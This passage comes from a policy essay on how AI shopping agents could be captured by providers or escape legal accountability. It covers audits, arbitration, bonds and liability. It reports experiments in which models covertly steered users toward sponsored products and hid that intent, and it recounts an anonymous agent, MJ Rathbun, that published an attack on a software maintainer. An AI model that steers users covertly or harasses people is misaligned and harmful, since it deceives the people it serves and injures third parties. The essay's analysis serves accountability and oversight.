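According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, consumers, merchants and card issuers can all consult Verifiable Intent's record. This would help a consumer somewhat by protecting the evidence of what she authorised, but it would not protect the record of how her agent searched.

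EMVCo, a technical body owned by the major card networks, published a draft in 2026 for a shared system called Intent Services. EMVCo says companies involved in a payment could use it to register a customer's instructions and retrieve them before, during and after the purchase. The provider would no longer have sole control of the record, but the networks would have a large say in who could read it. EMVCo describes access for "payment participants". Unless that term includes customers, the traveller would have to ask a company for a copy of her own instructions.

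### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required them to have their pollution audited each year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative at about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements.

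Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories it covered then cut their pollution. The new system changed several things at once, so the result does not show that random assignment alone would be enough.

Auditing an AI agent is harder than measuring smoke because an agent may behave differently each time. An inspector who repeated an audit would need many test purchases to tell whether the first auditor was dishonest or just happened to see different behavior. But in both kinds of audit, an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year has a reason to overlook faults.

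European law has only partly dealt with this. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Each platform still chooses its own auditor, although the Act bars firms that have recently sold the platform other services and limits how long one firm can keep the job.

Auditing firms can reply that their business depends on their reputation. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron turned out to have hidden enormous debts. That punished Andersen severely, but only after it had approved Enron's accounts for years and investors had lost their money.

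### Who chooses the forum?

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to private arbitration. OpenAI's American terms did so in 2025, although users could opt out within 30 days or bring individual cases in small-claims court. Under similar terms, the traveller could sue her provider for the $580 but could not join a class action with thousands of other customers whose agents had made the same mistake.

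This matters most for small losses. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined about 1,060 arbitration cases over financial products from 2010 and 2011. The arbitrators awarded consumers a total of less than $175,000 in damages, though many cases settled on unknown terms. Class-action settlements over a five-year period provided at least $1.1 billion for some 34 million people, or about $32 each, which few of them would have pursued alone.

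Companies can also change where disputes are heard when the current forum stops suiting them. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, after Echo users filed about 75,000 individual claims and left it facing tens of millions of dollars in fees. It brought arbitration back in its August 2026 terms.

Arbitration can be faster and less formal than a court, and the company often pays most of the fees. Customers would keep these advantages if they could choose arbitration after a dispute began. Under British law, a term that forces a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair and does not bind the consumer. American states have less freedom to pass such laws, because the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against class-action waivers, though Congress could change that law.

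Card networks are a different kind of forum, because they write the rules for disputes between other companies. In October 2015 they changed who pays for counterfeit-card fraud in American shops. Banks had previously paid for most of it, but under the new rule the cost fell on whichever side, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chip technology. No legislature voted on the change, and some shops had to pay for fraud while they waited for the industry to certify their new chip readers. Merchants sued, alleging that the networks had colluded.

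The change also worked. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit-card losses had fallen by 87% at shops that had switched to chips. A network could use the same power to make providers pay when their agents ignore instructions. But it could just as easily make merchants or cardholders pay. The law would stop this only where those affected have rights that network rules cannot remove, such as the American right to dispute a credit-card charge.

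### Agents that serve someone else

A provider does not need to control any of these institutions if it can quietly influence what the agent chooses. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while appearing to work only for its user. The paper warns that users may be unable to detect this influence and so have no reason to resist it.

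Suppose two airlines offer the traveller refundable tickets, one for $560 and one for $590, and the more expensive airline pays her agent's provider a commission. The agent buys the $590 ticket. It has followed her instructions and stayed under her $600 limit. Every signature is valid and the receipt is accurate, but she has paid $30 too much.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that agents could steer people towards more profitable but less suitable products, and that personalisation could make this harder to notice. It adds that steering which harms consumers' economic interests is likely to be illegal in Britain. The paper analyses risks and does not measure how often steering happens.

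Two experiments suggest that steering people would be easy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues asked about 2,000 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI model. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time when the search engine displayed it prominently, and 61% of the time when the model tried to persuade them. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected them.

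In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu and colleagues gave models instructions that set a company's interests against the user's. Most of the models put the company first in at least some situations. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. The study shows that a provider could steer its customers without retraining a model, though not that any provider gives its agents such instructions. The models tested are now old.

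Neither experiment tested an agent that buys unaided, but an agent can steer what people buy even if they don't let it pay. In a survey cited by PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, while 37% would let it authorise payments.

A receipt for one purchase cannot reveal steering, because any single choice may have an innocent reason. Stocker and Lehr therefore call for a system to measure agents' behaviour across many transactions. A tester could offer an agent two equivalent tickets at the same price 1,000 times, varying at random which airline pays the commission. A neutral agent would choose the paying airline about 500 times, and almost always between 469 and 531 times. If an agent chose the paying airline 560 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The tester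 would need to know who pays the provider, so the law would have to require providers to disclose this.

The European Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries before fining Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. The investigation took almost seven years, and Google's appeals lasted until 2024. Using test purchases to check an agent for similar favouritism would be much quicker, provided that the agent could not recognise them as tests.

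### The case for private rules

Companies write most of these rules partly because nobody else has done so. AP2 went from announcement to a version for unattended purchases in about seven months, while the American securities regulators' audit trail took ten years to begin receiving brokers' data. Companies also understand systems that legislators rarely see. The FIDO Alliance has already helped bring passkeys, a safer replacement for passwords, into wide use.

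Competition may also restrain the providers. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines personal agents that negotiate for their users over everything from delivery routes to new buildings. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Under his proposal, the law would set outer limits, companies would offer agents with different rules within those limits, and users would adjust their agents to suit themselves. He expects agents to be loyal mainly because providers compete. If users can switch very easily, he argues, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned".

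There are already some signs that competition could limit these companies' power. American Express has promised to cover some agents' mistakes, although no law requires it to. In security tests by Louck and colleagues, an attack that worked on every Google model rarely worked on one competitor's, so customers could benefit from comparing agents. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single payment protocol will win, which should make it harder for any one company to dictate terms.

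But Krier's argument requires customers to notice a disloyal agent and to be able to leave it easily. The e-book experiment casts doubt on the first condition. The second is also doubtful today, because a customer who leaves can take her stated preferences with her but probably not what the agent has inferred about her. Competition could also reward disloyalty if a provider used its commissions to fund a free agent and customers compared subscription prices but not fares.

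Krier accepts some of these limits. He says the hardest part of his scheme is designing an agent that is loyal to its user and proving that it is. He also thinks courts must enforce agents' agreements, and some people may need publicly funded agents or a legal right to one. His case for competition is therefore compatible with outside testing, and would be stronger with it, because published results would give customers the information they need to abandon a bad agent.

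### Which safeguards would help?

No single safeguard works against every form of capture.

| What companies might control | Most useful safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Votes and funding for consumer groups | Companies could still outvote them |
| Registers | Several registers, with outside appeals | Websites may keep the default |
| Logs | Copies for customers and counterparties | Nobody outside sees the agent's search |
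| Auditors | Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks | Few people are qualified |
| Forums | Legal rights that contracts cannot remove | Customers must still make a claim |
| The agent's choices | Secret test purchases | Agents may recognise the tests |

Open governance is probably the weakest of these. One consumer group on the FIDO Alliance's board would have one vote in 45. It could usefully raise problems early and publicise what the companies decided, but it could not block their decisions. It would also need years of funding for staff to follow the technical work.

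Copies and legal minimums are more valuable because they still protect the customer after a company has taken control of another part of the system. If the traveller holds a signed copy of her instruction, her provider gains little by losing its log. If the law makes the provider pay when its agent disregards an express instruction, she keeps her claim even if the payment standard has no field for refunds. The provider would then have its own reason to ask for that field.

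Stigler's argument applies to legislatures too, and providers will lobby over any legal minimum. A short rule is easier to defend against that lobbying than a long one. Voters and journalists can understand a law that makes a provider pay when its agent ignores what the customer asked for. They would notice an exception that made the law useless, but few of them would notice a missing field in a payment specification.

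## Can controllers escape the rules?

A law that makes providers pay when their agents ignore instructions would help the traveller with the $580 ticket, because her provider is a company with an address and a bank account. It would do little for someone who lost money to an agent with no known owner. Legal rules bind only people whom a court can find, who have something to lose, and whose actions are recorded. Critics can therefore object that anyone who wants to misuse an agent will avoid at least one of these conditions, and that only honest users will bear the burden of complying.

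Controllers evade a rule when they arrange matters so that it does not cover a transaction or nobody can enforce it. Their methods, some of them legal, can include using the discretion a rule gives them, acting off the record, hiding who they are, and keeping too little money to pay a judgment.

### How large must a penalty be?

Economists usually start from a model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the model, a person compares the gain from breaking a rule, g, with the sanction, F, multiplied by the probability of detection, p. The sanction deters them only if pF is greater than g.

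Suppose a controller gains $10 each time its agent overcharges a customer, and the authorities detect 2% of the overcharges. To make overcharging unprofitable on average, the sanction for each detected overcharge must exceed $10 ÷ 0.02 = $500. But if the controller is a shell company, which exists mainly on paper, it may have only $200, and it cannot lose more than that however large a sanction the law allows.

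| Chance of detection | Sanction needed to deter a $10 gain | Most that a company with $200 can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than $500 | $4 |
| 5% | More than $200 | $10 |
| 10% | More than $100 | $20 |

When the chance of detection is 2%, overcharging is still worthwhile for the shell company, and a larger fine wouldn't change that. Better detection can deter it, because a $200 fine is enough when the chance is 10%.

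The model assumes that people calculate, and many don't. It also leaves out other consequences, such as a ruined reputation. But it helps explain why evasion works. Discretion, missing records and hidden identities all reduce the chance of detection, while a lack of money limits the sanction. Agents worsen the problem because they can repeat a $10 wrong thousands of times, and few victims will pursue so small a loss.

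### Rules that let companies decide whether they apply

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how discretion can weaken a disclosure rule. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city has had to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

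The study could not show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites had broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules narrow this further, for instance to cases where a tool's score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, and they need not publish their conclusions. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

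Discretion may also distort the published audits. Nearly all of those in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also lets employers exclude certain periods of data from an audit if they disclose the choice, and leaves auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

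In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one violation among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 potential violations that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the agency had detected about 6% of the violations at the companies it had examined. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

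According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Applicants also often don't know that software screened them, which makes it hard for them to complain. The penalty for a first violation is $500. At a 6% detection rate, the expected penalty is $30, far less than the price of an audit. Each further day of use is a separate violation, so the total can grow large, but only for employers the agency catches.

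A rule for AI agents could fail in the same way. If it covered only decisions made "without human involvement", a company could have an employee approve every decision and consider itself exempt. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap in *SCHUFA*, but other gaps remain. For example, under the appeals court's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity, liability may depend on where an agent runs, which its provider can choose.

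Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring everyone the rule might cover to make a public statement. A company, for example, would state whether an agent makes or recommends its refund decisions and explain any exemption it claims. Any customer could then spot a company that had failed to make the statement, which would be a violation, as would making a false one. An honest small business would have to fill out a short form once a year.

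### Business off the record

American securities firms must preserve their business communications so that regulators can inspect them, but many of their employees used WhatsApp and personal text messages instead. JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $200 million in December 2021, and by September 2022 the penalties against all firms had reached $2.01 billion (Fortune, 2022). Another 26 firms agreed to pay about $393 million in August 2024 (Bloomberg, *SEC Says It Fined 26 Firms in Latest WhatsApp Probe Fallout*, 2024), and 12 more settled for $63 million in January 2025 (Cavanaugh, *Charles Schwab & 11 other firms fined $63M by SEC*, 2025).

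The regulators did not have to prove that the missing messages concealed fraud, because failing to keep them was itself the violation. Without this rule, a firm would do better to lose an incriminating record than to produce it. In its statement on the August 2024 cases, reproduced in Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications*, the regulator said that the people involved included supervisors and senior managers, who should have stopped the practice.

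Companies that use agents could create similar gaps. A manager might change how a refund agent treats customers through a setting that isn't logged, just as a company with a weak case might prefer not to issue a receipt. Missing records of dealings between agents may be harder to detect than missing text messages, because a text usually leaves a copy on someone else's phone, while two programs can settle a deal without leaving any record unless one of them is set up to keep one.

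Regulators can improve detection by rewarding firms that report their own violations. In February 2024, 16 firms agreed to pay a combined total of more than $81 million in penalties. According to Mayer Brown's *WhatsApp All Over Again* (2024), most of the penalties ranged from $8 million to $16 million, but one firm paid $1.25 million because, the regulator said, it had reported itself and cooperated. A provider that discovers a gap in its logs should get a similar discount, since often no one else will know about the gap.

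These cases don't show that the fines changed behaviour. New settlements continued for more than three years, although many concerned messages sent before the first fines. The firms also had licences to protect and plenty of money, and regulators knew where to find them. An anonymous person running an agent at home has none of these vulnerabilities.

### Six days without an owner

Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, met such a person. The agent that attacked him, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Shambaugh reconstructed what it did from public records on GitHub, where programmers share code. It was active for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published its 1,100-word attack eight hours in. He called it "untraceable".

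The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a message that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They claimed that they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

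Nobody has verified this story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had written it while posing as an AI. Each possibility implies a different degree of blame, and only the operator's own logs could show which is true.

Little happened to the operator. The agent had already posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as evidence. The account then became inactive. He found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them.

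The outcome was different when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error, its reporter apologised by name, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Shambaugh contrasted the two cases. Readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations, and Ars Technica had a reputation to protect.

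He might have been able to identify the operator through the courts. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then seek orders requiring websites to reveal who runs an account. Since *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), many courts have first asked for evidence that the claim has merit, which protects anonymous critics from lawsuits meant to intimidate them. Even a successful request produces only the details the operator gave when opening the account. The operator chose to come forward, so it is unclear whether a lawsuit would have worked.

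### Agents with their own money

A victim may find it easier to trace an agent's money than to identify the agent's owner. Any person or program that holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the funds in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI bot that posted on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, was publicly known, so a victim could have sued him. If the only copy of a key is inside a program whose creator nobody can identify, a court can rule that the money belongs to the victim but cannot order anyone to hand it over. Money held in the largest dollar stablecoins is easier to recover, because the companies that issue these tokens and promise to redeem them for dollars can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet.

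A court has already ruled against an organisation that claimed to have nobody in charge. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and money in blockchain software, and its members vote using digital tokens. The founders of one trading platform transferred control of it to Ooki DAO, hoping, according to American regulators, to put it beyond their reach. The regulators sued the DAO anyway, and a judge let them deliver the legal papers through the website's help chat and discussion forum. In 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay about $640,000. The founders, whom the regulators could name, had already settled for $250,000.

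A bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in 2026 would recognise DAOs in company law and create "automated companies", which could operate without employees. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company, not the AI, would have the rights and debts. Accounts of the original text differ on how much human control it required. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported that an automated company would need a human administrator, but iProfesional cited researchers who found that AI agents could fill its board. A DAO would need a human representative and a promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

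The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that companies without an accountable human would leave a gap in liability. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), President Javier Milei replied that greater risks strengthen the case for a company, because victims then have identifiable assets to claim. A victim is better off with a company to sue than with an anonymous wallet, but forming a company does not ensure that it has enough money to pay the claim. Milei also suggested that an AI might fear bankruptcy as a kind of death and therefore take fewer risks. Even if some AI did, its controller might start another company.

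In August Patricia Bullrich, the leader of the government's senators, promised to require that someone be responsible for every automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the responsible party could be a "legal person", which includes another company, so a shell company with no assets might qualify unless the final text sets a minimum for its assets. According to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, the academic proposal behind the bill included insurance and a committee of people who would share liability, but the bill specifies neither. The bill was still in committee at the end of September.

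The bill would not reach the people who most want to hide. The president's office told CNA that anonymous DAOs could keep operating outside the new system and would lose only its benefits. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) reports that Argentina's company regulator already lets businesses use an electronic address as their official domicile and contribute cryptocurrency as capital. This makes honest companies cheaper to start, but a victim looking for someone to sue may find only an electronic address.

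### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if they have too little money to pay what a court awards. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that such people take too little care and do too many risky things, because part of the cost falls on their victims. They also have little reason to buy insurance, since they would be paying to cover losses they could otherwise leave to others.

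Suppose a company has $200 and its booking agent has a 2% chance of causing a $580 loss. A $5 check would halve that chance, which makes it worth buying because it prevents an average of $5.80 in losses. But the company can lose no more than its $200, so the check saves it only $2 on average, and it doesn't buy it. This can happen even if the company is honest and isn't hiding from anyone. A student with little money who runs an agent has the same incentives.

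Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, especially if they set it up without enough money or mixed its funds with their own. Courts do this sparingly, and the victim must first find the owners and pay for the lawsuit, which is rarely worthwhile for a $580 loss.

### Making counterparties check

If hidden controllers are hard to reach, the law can put duties on the people they deal with. Gillian Hadfield's "off-switch", for example, depends on shops and banks checking the register.

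An experiment on shell companies suggests how such a duty might work in practice. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted confidentiality and e-mailed about 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. International standards call for these firms to identify their clients, but 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens did better than those in rich countries such as the United States. Someone therefore needs to test whether people carry out a duty to check, and regulators could do this by sending unregistered agents to make small purchases.

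Even a well-enforced duty to check would miss agents that pass for people, counterparties who collude, and harms that involve no sale. Shambaugh, for example, bought nothing from the agent MJ Rathbun, so only GitHub or the agent's web host could have checked it.

The burden would fall heavily on small users. Someone who experiments with a free agent would have to put their name on a register, and a small shop might refuse all agents rather than check them. An exemption for purchases below, say, $100 would spare most of these people, but payment firms would have to watch for large purchases split into small ones.

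### Bonds and insurance

Requiring controllers to deposit a bond in advance ensures that they have some assets to pay with. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of detection, a bond of just over $500 would deter a single $10 overcharge. But one agent can harm many people before anybody notices. If it cost 1,000 travellers $580 each, a $500 bond would cover only 50 cents of each traveller's loss.

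Larger bonds protect victims better but shut out people who cannot afford them. At 5% interest, tying up $500 costs $25 a year, which might be more than an agent saves a household. One reader of Shambaugh's blog proposed that open-source projects charge agents $100 in bitcoin for each code submission. The fee would discourage careless operators without requiring their names, but would also keep out a capable student with no money. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent might extort the fee from someone.

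Insurance spreads the cost, so a small user pays a premium instead of a large deposit. In a 2005 article on compulsory insurance, Shavell explains that such insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums to match. Otherwise, it can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers of AI agents would need reliable logs, as well as figures on how often agents cause losses, and those figures are missing.

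Some people would go uninsured. In the United States, about one driver in seven had no insurance in 2022, according to the Insurance Research Council, even though nearly every state requires it and cars have number plates. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers from a levy on insurers. A similar fund for agents, with a levy on providers, could compensate people even when nobody identified the controller. It would need to guard against invented claims, and honest users would pay for it through their subscriptions. It also would not deter hidden controllers, because they would lose nothing.

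### Liability for providers and payment firms

Providers are easier to find than their users and usually have more money. Making them liable works best when one company supplies the whole agent, as one did for the traveller. MJ Rathbun's operator used several companies' models, and each company saw only part of what the agent was doing. Making any of them pay for the whole attack would be harsh. Requiring them to keep records of who held each account, and to give those records to a court that orders disclosure, would be more reasonable.

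Neither duty reaches people who run freely available models on their own computers, as Shambaugh points out. Legislators could make whoever publishes a model liable for everything others do with it, but a volunteer developer could not bear that risk and might stop publishing. Honest users would then lose the agents that leave them least dependent on a large provider.

Payment firms can cut off sellers that courts cannot find. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the business behind junk e-mail, partly by buying the advertised goods. The sellers used many websites and changed them easily, but a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. Pressure on those banks could therefore disrupt the trade more than closing websites one at a time. A hidden controller who collects card payments through an agent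 depends on banks in the same way.

Cryptocurrency weakens this approach, though the controller must eventually find someone who accepts the currency or exchanges it for ordinary money. The approach does not work at all against agents that cause harm without taking payment.

Payment firms that had to cover such losses would probably become too cautious. A small seller who earns a firm $30 a year in fees is not worth the risk of a $580 claim, so the firm might close the account on slight suspicion. An innocent seller could lose most of their income. Any law that makes payment firms liable should therefore require them to give reasons for closing an account and to offer a quick review by a person who can reopen it. The law could also limit their liability to cases where they ignored a specific warning, which would leave some victims unpaid but give firms less reason to drop small customers.
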